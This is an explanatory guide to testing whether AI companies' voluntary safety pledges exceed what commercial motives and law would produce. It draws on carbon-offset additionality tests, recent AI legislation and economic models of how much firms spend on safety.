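# How to tell whether pledged AI safety measures exceed what commercial motives would produce

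## The question and the two carbon-offset tests behind it

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the US government that they would red-team their most powerful new models. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, so that the developer finds the faults first. The pledge, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers testing by company staff and outsiders for risks that include weapons development, hacking and self-replication. One stated reason for the testing is commercial. Companies that sign "understand that robust red-teaming is essential for building successful products".

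Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reported for CNN that most of the signatories already ran internal red-team exercises before the pledge. The pledge added a commitment by all of them to let outside experts test their systems before release. White House officials conceded that some companies had already put some of the commitments into practice. A company that red-teams its next model with its own staff has therefore kept that part of the pledge, but it would probably have done the same without the pledge, which leaves open what the pledge changed.

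Carbon-offset markets have faced this problem, which they call additionality, for more than twenty years. An action is additional if it would not have happened without the scheme that claims credit for it, which here is the pledge. Judging this requires a level for comparison. The commercial baseline is the level of a safety measure that a firm would choose for reliability, liability and reputation alone, with no pledge and no legal duty. The legal floor is the level the law already requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would put 40 expert-days into red-teaming a model for commercial reasons, that the law requires 20, and that the company promises and delivers 50. The pledge then accounts for 10 days. If the company had promised and delivered only 40, the pledge would account for none.

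Two other measures raise the same question. Security hardening protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and internal systems from theft or tampering. Staged release means giving selected users access to a model first and wider groups access later. A company may want either for commercial reasons, since stolen weights are a lost asset and a small first group of users finds bugs cheaply. On security, signatories to the 2023 text promise something close to what commercial motives would produce anyway. They undertake to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business", with insider-threat protection to match that of their most valuable trade secrets. Even so, a firm that had guarded its weights less carefully than its other secrets would have had to change its practices.

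The US government still relies on such promises. In September 2026 six companies signed a new accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, with no announced means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some of the six companies might have hired an auditor anyway, to reassure investors or large customers, and the deadlines don't show which.

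### How the Clean Development Mechanism tests a project

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Under the CDM, a project that cut greenhouse gas emissions in a developing country could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent, and sell the credits to polluters elsewhere, who counted them against their own limits. If the project would have gone ahead without the credits, selling them raises total emissions, because the buyer pollutes more without any additional cut to offset it.

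To keep such projects out, the CDM's board adopted a step-by-step procedure in 2004 and has revised it several times. The procedure is the *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* of the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention. Under a draft of the tool's fifth version, a developer who wants credits for a wind farm first lists the realistic alternatives, which must include the same wind farm built without credits. The developer then removes any alternative that breaks the law, unless they can show that nobody enforces that law. If the wind farm is the only lawful option left, it is not additional, because the law would have brought it about.

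Next comes the investment analysis, which asks whether the project would be attractive without the revenue from credits. The developer works out the project's financial return with that revenue left out, and compares it with the return on the alternatives or with a benchmark. For a project that has no income apart from credits, it is enough to show that some alternative costs less. The developer must also vary the main assumptions, and the result counts only if it holds across a realistic range of them. (A developer may argue instead that some barrier, such as a lack of skilled labour, stands in the way.)

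Common-practice analysis, the tool's "credibility check", then tests that answer against what similar operators do. If the region already has many comparable wind farms, the claim that wind farms there are unprofitable looks doubtful, and the developer has to identify an essential difference, such as a subsidy the earlier farms received that has since ended. The comparison excludes other CDM projects because they also had credits, so they are not evidence of what happens without them.

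Both tests remain in use. In February 2026, the UNFCCC still listed the tool's seventh version, in force since November 2012, as active. Gold Standard, a large certifier of carbon credits, issued new mandatory rules for the second test in *Common Practice Analysis* (2025).

### How well the tests worked

The tests have a poor record. *Investment Additionality in the CDM* (Ecometrica, 2010) compared rates of return with and without credits for a sample of 222 registered projects, all of which had to pass the tests to be registered. For 26% of them, the credits added less than two percentage points. It is hard to believe that so small a gain decided whether every one of these projects went ahead, though it might have for a project that was almost profitable enough without credits. Landfill gas and biogas projects gained considerably more than wind and hydropower projects.

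The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, and its partners made a larger assessment. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) rated the main project types and concluded that 85% of the projects had a low likelihood of delivering reductions that were additional and not overestimated. Only 2% had a high likelihood. The 85% figure covers overcounting as well as non-additionality, and it comes from rating whole types of project, so it does not show that 85% of individual projects would have gone ahead anyway. Wind and hydropower made up about nine-tenths of the low group. They rated poorly because income from credits was small compared with construction costs and other revenue. Plants that destroyed industrial waste gases did much better on additionality. They earned almost nothing except credits, so there was little doubt that they had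 been built for the credits.

Cames and colleagues blamed the investment analysis in particular. It relies on figures that the developer knows better than the regulator does, and the developer profits from a particular answer. Where credits are a small part of the finances, ordinary uncertainty about costs and prices is much larger than their effect. They judged common-practice analysis more objective because it draws on the whole sector, but wanted it thoroughly reformed before anyone gave it more weight. They would have abolished the barrier argument as a separate route.

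In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) compared wind farms that received carbon credits with those that other developers built without them. Using data on more than 1,000 Indian wind farms, they looked for farms without credits that were built in the same place and year as a credited farm but were strictly less profitable. If the less profitable farm went ahead without credits, the more profitable one did not need them, as the London School of Economics (LSE) explains. By this method, at least 52% of the approved credits went to wind farms that developers would very likely have built anyway. The true share may be higher, because the method catches only farms with a less profitable neighbour built without credits. According to LSE, the CDM's board had approved 98% of the 666 applications for Indian wind farms.

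An assessor of AI pledges should therefore give more weight to what firms have done than to what they calculate. The CDM's answers were clearest where credits were almost the only reason to act. The AI counterpart is a safety measure that no customer, insurer or court rewards. If a measure recovers most of its own cost, an investment test will probably give an unclear answer, however careful the assessor is.

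### Where the analogy changes

A wind farm in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) earns revenue from carbon credits, which an analyst can subtract before recalculating the project's return. An analyst can't do the same for a company that signs an AI pledge, because it earns goodwill, lighter regulation or a rival's reciprocity, none of which has a price.

Goodwill is hard to classify because only part of it comes from the pledge. A firm whose models behave well gains a good reputation with or without a pledge, so that gain belongs in the commercial baseline. The extra credit it gets for publicly promising to do so should be attributed to the pledge. In practice the firm gains both at once, and an assessor will have to argue about how to divide them.

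Lighter regulation creates a danger like the CDM's. A non-additional credit does harm because it lets someone else pollute. A pledge that changes nothing inside the firm does harm only if lawmakers accept it in place of a law that would have required more. The 2026 accord was adopted in place of possible federal legislation, but whether Congress would have passed anything stricter is a separate counterfactual that is hard to establish.

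Reciprocity matters because rivals can undercut a firm that spends money on safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives this as a reason why voluntary commitments tend to erode. The strength of this pressure depends on how much customers will pay for safety. It affects the tests in two ways. First, a firm might be willing to red-team for longer if its competitors did the same, and a joint pledge could make that possible. An investment test that holds competitors' behaviour fixed would miss this effect. Second, the commercial baseline can fall. A promise to continue current practice may seem to add nothing when it is signed but become additional three years later, when a firm without a pledge would have cut the budget. The same situation arises in offset markets, where the Öko-Institut study advised buyers to favour, among others, existing projects that would stop cutting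 emissions if their funding ran out.

A tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same whether it comes from a landfill or a power station, so the CDM could add up the reductions from its projects and express its errors as a total. Safety has no common unit. An assessor can estimate how much a pledge strengthens one safety measure in its own units, such as expert-days of testing, the number of staff with access to the weights, or weeks of restricted release, but can't add these together. Even within one measure, the quantity may mislead, since fifty days of unimaginative testing may uncover fewer problems than ten days of good testing.

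The CDM also had advantages that AI pledges lack. Outside validators examined each developer's documents, and a common technology had hundreds of comparable projects. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, most of them have signed the same pledges, and their accounts do not show what each safety measure costs.

### Why a kept promise proves little

Checking whether companies kept a pledge is not enough to judge it, because they may have pledged something easy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about treaties between states in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted other scholars' finding that states mostly comply with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes in concerts by two districts' orchestras, one of which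 has lost most of its rehearsals. The counts are about equal, so she decides that rehearsals make no difference, overlooking that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have picked easier music.

States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed looking at a treaty's depth of cooperation, which in practice means how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is the same idea as additionality. In their model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cuts deepen. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If the same holds for companies, pledges with no enforcement should mostly be shallow.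 The companies also helped choose what they pledged. Diamond reports that they and the White House worked out the 2023 commitments together over months.

The best data on those commitments are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published. The average score was 53%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the study describes as "clearly incentivized by market forces", since a developer wants buyers to know what its product can do. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they make no models that generate either. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights, although a company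 may have good reasons not to publish its defences.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company was doing before it signed. Nor does a low score show that the commitments failed, because a company at 50% may have started from 20%. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, after signing, whether they acted differently than they otherwise would have. Without that disclosure, an assessor has to estimate the answer from outside.

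### The assessor's steps

No official body has adopted an additionality procedure for AI pledges. Steps 2 to 5 of the sequence below adapt the CDM tool but omit its barrier argument. Steps 1, 6 and 7 are new.

1. Restate the pledge so that it can turn out false: which firm, which measure, how much of it, and by what date.
2. List what the firm could realistically do instead. The list must include taking the same measure with no pledge, as well as a cheaper version and doing nothing.
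3. Find the legal floor and strike out every alternative that falls below it. The pledge gets no credit for what the law already demands.
4. Run the investment test, comparing the measure's private costs with its private benefits and leaving out whatever the firm gains from the pledge itself. Repeat it with different assumptions to see whether the answer survives.
5. Run the common-practice test by checking whether comparable firms take the measure without a pledge. If they do, look for a real difference that would explain why this firm would not.
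6. Combine the two results into an estimate, with a range, of how far the promised level exceeds the commercial baseline or the legal floor, whichever is higher.
7. Return after a year or two and compare the estimate with what the firm did, especially at moments when keeping the promise cost it money or time.

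## Turning a pledge into a statement that can be tested

A company that promises "robust" security can point to almost any spending on security and call the promise kept. Before an assessor can compare a pledge with a baseline, someone has to settle what the pledge commits the company to. Six details are enough for most purposes. No official guidance sets them out, so the list is a proposal:

- the measure, described as something people at the firm do
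- its level, in a unit that an outsider could count
- the models it covers
- the point in development by which the firm must finish
- the evidence of completion, meaning a document that would not exist if nobody had done the work
- the date of the decision, when the firm committed itself to the measure by approving a budget or signing a contract

The date matters because a firm that approved its testing budget a year before the pledge probably didn't do so because of the pledge. The gap has to be long, because companies and officials worked on the 2023 White House commitments for months, and a firm that expected them may have acted early. The date also determines which laws and competitors' practices belong in the comparison, and both have changed a great deal since 2023.

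### A red-teaming promise from Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen organisations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The document lists red-teaming among the practices that the signatories promise to follow. The table compares the original wording with a version that could turn out false. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

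| Element | Seoul wording | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats" | Staff and an outside team each try to make the model give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack unaided or evade monitoring |
| Level | None; signatories "implement current best practices" | 50 expert-days per model, at least 20 of them by the outside team |
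| Models covered | Those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Every new model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and every substantially modified version |
| Point in development | None for red-teaming; risk assessment comes "before deploying that model or system" and at other times "as appropriate" | Finished before anyone outside the firm, except testers, can use the model |
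| Evidence | "public transparency on the implementation", with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | A report, public on release day and signed by the outside team, that gives the days worked, the dangers tested and the changes the firm made |
| Date of decision | None | The day the firm approved the testing budget, from a dated internal document, for comparison with 21 May 2024 |

No signatory promised 50 expert-days, so an assessor who picks that number makes the pledge harder or easier to meet than it was. One remedy is to use the company's own number. The Seoul signatories also undertook to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they would handle severe risks, before the next summit in France. The assessor should use the level given in the framework, if there is one. Otherwise, the assessor should write a second version of the statement that requires only the least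 the pledge's wording allows, which here might be one outsider testing for one day. A company could arguably keep its promise by doing only that much, in which case the promise required very little of it.

The phrase "current best practices" weakens the pledge further, because it commits signatories only to matching what the best firms were already doing. Those firms could sign without changing anything, though a laggard might have had to change a lot. The signatories also kept the right to revise their approaches if they explained the changes publicly. An assessor should therefore save a copy of each framework as it first appeared and measure later conduct against that copy.

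On security, the same signatories promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", which any amount of spending would satisfy. A testable version might cap the number of employees who can copy the weights. The closest they come to promising to release models in steps is a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their governments. To be testable, a conditional promise like this must also specify what triggers it and who decides that the trigger has occurred. If no model ever reaches a threshold, the company's conduct will look the same whether it meant the promise or not.

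### What the law already requires

None of the four laws below bound the Seoul signatories when they made their pledges in 2024. Two did by December 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. As the law requires more over time, an old pledge adds less to it, and some of the measures that were additional in 2024 are now legal requirements.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring red-teaming. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold for such models at 10²⁵ training operations. It also lists duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical intrusion. *Recital 114*, an explanatory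 passage in the Act, adds that evaluation should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that testing may be internal or external "as appropriate". A company that sells such a model in Europe therefore has to do some red-teaming before release, but the Act doesn't specify how many days testing must last and doesn't always require outside testers.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

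The Act's Code of Practice is harder to classify, because it is voluntary but explains how to obey a law. Its requirements go beyond the text of Article 55. Signatories must write down in advance what level of risk they will accept, carry out a full risk assessment before release, and go ahead only if the risks fall within that level. CSET judged in 2025 that this went far beyond industry practice at the time. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that even adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

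The Code resembles a pledge because a company can leave it, unlike the Act, but it also resembles part of the floor because the AI Office will probably expect something comparable from a company that stays out. The safest course is to use two floors in the later steps, with Article 55 alone as the low one and the Code as the high one.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the wording would allow them to report that no outside evaluator took part. A developer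 that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Because of that last rule, the assessor should set the legal floor at what the least demanding lawful framework would require, not at what the company's own framework requires. Suppose a company writes its 50 expert-days of red-teaming into its framework. California law now obliges it to deliver 50, and subtracting all 50 would leave nothing for the pledge, even though the company chose the number. It could have written 5, and it can still change the figure if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Anything the company wrote beyond the floor should therefore stay in the assessment, with a note that the law now helps to enforce it.

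How much SB 53 helps is in dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The Clean Development Mechanism let project developers disregard a law if they could show that nobody enforced it. By that test, SB 53 can't yet be disregarded, because it has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show that nobody enforces it.

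New York's law is close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle mostly the same subjects, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it adds nothing to the floor in December 2026, but it does count for any promise that a company has to carry out in 2027.

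Both legislatures noted in their bills that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. The laws made the practice a duty and extended it to large developers that had not followed it. If voluntary pledges helped establish the practice, they deserve some credit for the laws too, though nobody has measured how much. Subtracting what the law requires from what developers do leaves out that credit.

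Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. Signatories of the White House accord promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. On that schedule, those covered by Illinois law would do so about a year before they had to. After that, only what the accord's auditors do beyond the Illinois audit can count as more than legal compliance. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act and with its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

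For the three measures, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Measure | What the law requires | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | EU: documented adversarial testing. California: a public summary of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | The number of days, the choice of testers and, in many cases, whether outsiders take part |
| Security hardening | EU: adequate digital and physical protection. California: a public account of how the firm guards unreleased weights | Which attackers the defences must stop, and how many employees have access |
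| Staged release | EU: assessment and mitigation of systemic risks. California: a review of safeguards as part of the decision to deploy | Whether to release in steps at all, how many users come first and how long each step lasts |

A staged release does not postpone the Californian report, because deployment begins when the first ordinary customer gets access, however small the group. Giving evaluators access does not count as deployment.

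For a Californian company that also sells in Europe, the legal floor already requires some red-teaming before release and public disclosure of how far outsiders were involved, so both come out of the testable Seoul promise. The 50 days, the outside team's share of them and its signature on the report go on to the investment and common-practice tests. The result differs for smaller models, because one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, would fall under the European rules but not the American ones.

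### When a state makes the pledge

The Seoul summit also produced promises by governments, which are easy to confuse with the companies' promises. The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but the companies made them. Separately, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies had just promised to set their own thresholds, so a government could later endorse whatever its companies had written and report that it had kept its promise.

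The six details still apply to a state's pledge, but the measure has to be something the state does, such as passing a law, funding a testing institute or closing its market to untested models. The assessor then has to estimate both what the companies would do without the state's action and what the state would do without the agreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Northland hosts three frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) and Southland hosts none. The two states agree that every frontier model will get 50 expert-days of red-teaming before release. Without regulation, Northland's companies would do 30 days. Its parliament was already going to require 40, and because of the agreement it requires 50. Northland's law therefore adds 20 days to what the companies would have done, but only 10 of those are due to the agreement. If the two states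 had agreed on 30 days, the companies would have met the target without a new law, and the agreement would have added nothing.

The evidence for the 40 has to come from before the talks began. Draft bills, budget plans and consultation papers are the natural sources, though a government that expects an agreement may hold back a bill to offer as a concession.

Southland could promise that all frontier developers on its territory will do 50 days of testing, and keep the promise without doing anything. To have any effect, Southland must use something it controls. Suppose it bars the sale of models with fewer than 50 days of testing, which it would not have done without the agreement. Developers may stay away if its market is small. If they want to sell there, other countries can benefit too, because a model tested for 50 days to meet Southland's rule has had that testing wherever else it is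 used. Writing about the EU, CSET similarly argues that companies are unlikely to build separate models for different jurisdictions because training is so expensive.

In this example, though, removing Southland's ban alone would change nothing, because Northland's law already guarantees the 50 days, but Southland may still have contributed. Northland's parliament may have gone from 40 to 50 only because its companies stood to lose Southland's customers, and the ban would still protect those customers if Northland later repealed its law. Removing both signatures at once is a better test. Without the agreement the level is 40 days and with it 50, so the two states together have added 10. An assessor who only wants to know whether the agreement made a difference doesn't need to decide how to divide those 10 days between them.

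## Economic models of how much safety a firm would buy unprompted

An assessor can look up the legal minimum in statutes, but companies don't publish what they would have spent on safety without a pledge. Economic models show which facts that figure depends on and how much a wrong guess about one of them would change the estimate, though they can't supply the figure itself.

### A firm that bears part of the harm

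This illustrative model uses invented numbers and has one firm and one kind of accident, with all amounts in millions of dollars. If the firm spends nothing on safety, the accident is certain and does harm H. If it spends x, the expected harm falls to H/(1 + x), so the first few million reduce the harm a lot and each further million reduces it by less.

The firm does not bear all of this harm. Its internalised share, s, is the fraction that comes back to it through lost customers, lawsuits and a damaged name. The rest falls on other people. A firm that cares only about money picks the x that makes its total cost as small as possible:

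x + sH/(1 + x)

An extra million is worth spending if it cuts the firm's own part of the expected harm by more than a million. The saving is roughly sH/(1 + x)², which shrinks as x grows. The firm stops when the saving is down to one million, which gives

x = √(sH) − 1

or no spending at all if sH is below 1. Let H be 10,000, or ten billion dollars. A firm that bore the whole harm would spend 99, while a firm that bears 4% of it spends 19. If the second firm pledges to spend 15, the pledge changes nothing. If it pledges 60, the pledge adds 41.

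| Internalised share | Commercial baseline | A pledge of 15 adds | A pledge of 60 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 6 | 51 |
| 4% | 19 | 0 | 41 |
| 16% | 39 | 0 | 21 |
| 100% | 99 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the square root, a large error in the share leads to a smaller error in spending. An assessor who knows only that the share is between 1% and 16% can still conclude that the pledge of 60 adds at least 21, but can't tell whether the pledge of 15 adds anything.

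It is often easier to run the formula backwards. A pledge to spend P adds something only if the internalised share is below (1 + P)²/H. For the pledge of 60, the assessor only has to judge whether the firm bears more or less than about 37% of the harm. For the pledge of 15, the threshold is 2.6%, and judging which side of it a firm is on would take much better evidence.

How much the firm would spend unprompted also depends on how quickly spending reduces harm. If harm fell as H/(1 + x)², each million would do more, and the firm with a 4% share would stop at about 8 million instead of 19 million. The pledge of 15 million would then add almost 7 million to what the firm would have spent anyway. Nobody knows the shape of this curve for most AI safety measures, so the formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for producing a figure for an assessment.

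The pledge of 15 costs the 4% firm nothing to keep. The pledge of 60 spares other people about 320 in expected harm but leaves the firm about 28 worse off than its own best choice. A firm driven by profit will keep the larger pledge only if signing brings it at least 28 in goodwill or lighter regulation, or if someone can punish it for stopping.

### What raises and lowers the share

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, examined why a company would want to make its AI safe. They found that the usual incentives come from markets, liability law and regulation. Customers who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it, a company that releases a dangerous product loses its reputation, and victims can sue. If markets worked well and everyone knew the expected harm exactly, companies would invest the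 socially optimal amount in safety, and the internalised share in the model above would be 100%.

Askell and colleagues doubted that AI comes close to these conditions. Customers can't inspect a complex AI model, just as airline passengers can't inspect aviation software, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. The company may not know how dangerous its model is either. An overconfident company, which underestimates H in the economic model, will spend too little on safety even if it would pay for every accident. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose likenesses are used to make intimate images without their consent.

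The share of the harm that a firm bears falls further as accidents get worse, because a company can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this problem as a standard reason for making insurance compulsory. Suppose a firm has 400 to lose. If the accident does harm of 10,000, the firm bears 4% and spends 19 on safety. If the accident does harm of 1,000,000, the firm still spends 19, while a firm that bore the full harm would spend 999. Askell and colleagues say in a note that companies may give too little weight to the most extreme risks if their ability to pay caps what they can lose.

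A company's internalised share of the possible harm varies from one risk to another. Red-teaming a chatbot for rude or false answers protects the company against losses that it would mostly bear itself, so its commercial baseline for that work may be high. Red-teaming the same model for help with biological weapons guards against harm that would fall mostly on other people. An assessor should therefore test a pledge that covers both as two separate pledges. The size of each share depends on what customers, courts and insurers do.

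Askell and colleagues also treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They did this because it gives a kind of worst case, but they didn't find the assumption plausible, since these companies are run and staffed by people who care about the effects of their work. The commercial baseline leaves out what those people would do out of conscience, so comparing a pledge with it can overstate what the pledge added. If a company's engineers would have insisted on 30 days of red-teaming regardless of profit, and the commercial baseline is 20, then a pledge of 30 appears to add 10 days when it adds none. The common-practice test partly corrects this error because it measures what firms do, whatever their motives.

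### A provider and its competing clients

Many AI products pass through more than one company before they reach a customer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model and several client firms that build it into competing products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The companies act in this order:

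1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train its model on.
2. It bargains with each client over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Each company foresees what will happen at the later stages, so Tsoy solves the model from the end backwards. In the main version only the clients pay for accidents. For each unit sold, a client's accident cost is b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the provider's safety data, k is the client's own, and b sets how expensive a lack of data is. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a client's particular task. The exponent β says how quickly extra data makes accidents rarer. Tsoy took the shape of the curve from research on how a model's errors fall as its training data grows. (Gordon and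 Loeb used the same formula for security breaches in 2002.)

Each client aims for a total amount of safety data, which Tsoy calls k_m:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the cost of an item of data, and A is how strongly the client's profit reacts to its costs. The client subtracts what the provider's data is worth to it from the total it wants, and collects the rest. If β and λ are both 1 and the provider has done no extra safety training, the client collects √(Ab) − 1, which is the formula from the one-firm illustration with Ab in place of sH.

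Clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A client with a safer chatbot has lower costs than its rivals, so it takes customers from them. Those customers are a gain to the client but not to the industry as a whole. With five clients, β = 1, and products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each client aims for about one and a half times as much safety data as would maximise joint profit. Maximising joint profit is a low standard, though, because it ignores harm to anyone outside the industry. Adding competitors doesn't always increase investment in safety, since competition also shrinks the profits that a safer product protects.

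The provider may invest too little in safety data because the data helps every client at once, while the provider pays the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it sells subscriptions, has enough bargaining power to get half of the benefit, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the clients are still collecting their own data, the provider collects only about a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The clients would collectively gain by paying it to collect more, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately.

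In an appendix, Tsoy considers the case where the provider pays for some of the accidents. Splitting the existing liability between provider and clients doesn't change investment, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. New liability can change investment. It usually raises it, but can lower it if safety data can't reduce the new costs, because these make the whole business less profitable. An assessor should therefore ask how much of the harm the provider and its clients bear together. Looking only at the lawsuits a frontier developer might face would understate its incentive to be careful.

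In the model, a provider can also do more than it would have done without a pledge and still not make the finished product safer. Suppose each client aims for a total of 100, ρ is 0.5, and the provider collects 400 items of safety data without a pledge. This data contributes 20 to a client's total, so the client adds 80. If the provider pledges and collects 2,500 items, its data contributes 50, the client cuts its own contribution to 50, and the total is still 100. The product would become safer only if the provider collected more than 10,000 items. An assessor who looks at a single company would miss this offset.

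Tsoy then adds a legal minimum for the finished product's safety. If the minimum is at or below k_m, nobody's investment changes, because the clients would have reached that level anyway. If it is higher, the clients have to raise their total, and the provider never responds by investing less. A minimum that applies only to the provider doesn't change the provider's investment if the provider was already meeting it.

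A legal minimum at or below what firms would choose anyway resembles an empty pledge, such as a pledge of 15 by a firm that would spend 19. Tsoy writes only about regulation, so applying the result to pledges is an extension. It works for low pledges but not for high ones, because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. That assumption makes a high legal minimum bind, but a company may drop a high pledge that nobody enforces.

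The model also excludes catastrophic risk. It covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which are common enough that more data predictably reduces them. Tsoy's formula therefore can't provide a baseline for the severe threats in the Seoul red-teaming promise. It is more informative about the ordinary testing that makes a product reliable.

### When a weak minimum lowers safety

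Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that setting a minimum safety requirement below what firms already do can make a product less safe. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* that the paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

Their simplest version has one provider and one specialist firm, which adapts the provider's model for a particular use. The provider first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. The two share the revenue, which grows with safety. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

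In their main example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the provider, to deliver at least 0.49, the provider can cut its contribution to zero, because the specialist has to make up the difference to stay in business. The provider keeps almost all of its revenue and saves the entire cost of its contribution. The specialist contributes 0.49, nearly twice as much as before, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without regulation.

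The loss can be larger than 0.01. Under the same equal split, Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum of 0.38 would lower it from 0.50 to 0.38, a drop of almost a quarter. They proved that in this simple version there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that reduces safety, as long as each firm gets some of the revenue.

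Tsoy did not find this effect, and attributed the difference to the quadratic costs in the earlier model and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas show a more specific difference in how the specialist or client responds when the provider contributes less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. If the provider cuts its contribution by 0.25, the product's total falls by 0.25 and the provider loses revenue, which discourages the cut. The legal minimum removes that deterrent because the specialist must then fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, clients fill the gap even without a law because they aim for a fixed total. A minimum at or below that total therefore gives the provider no new way to gain by contributing less.

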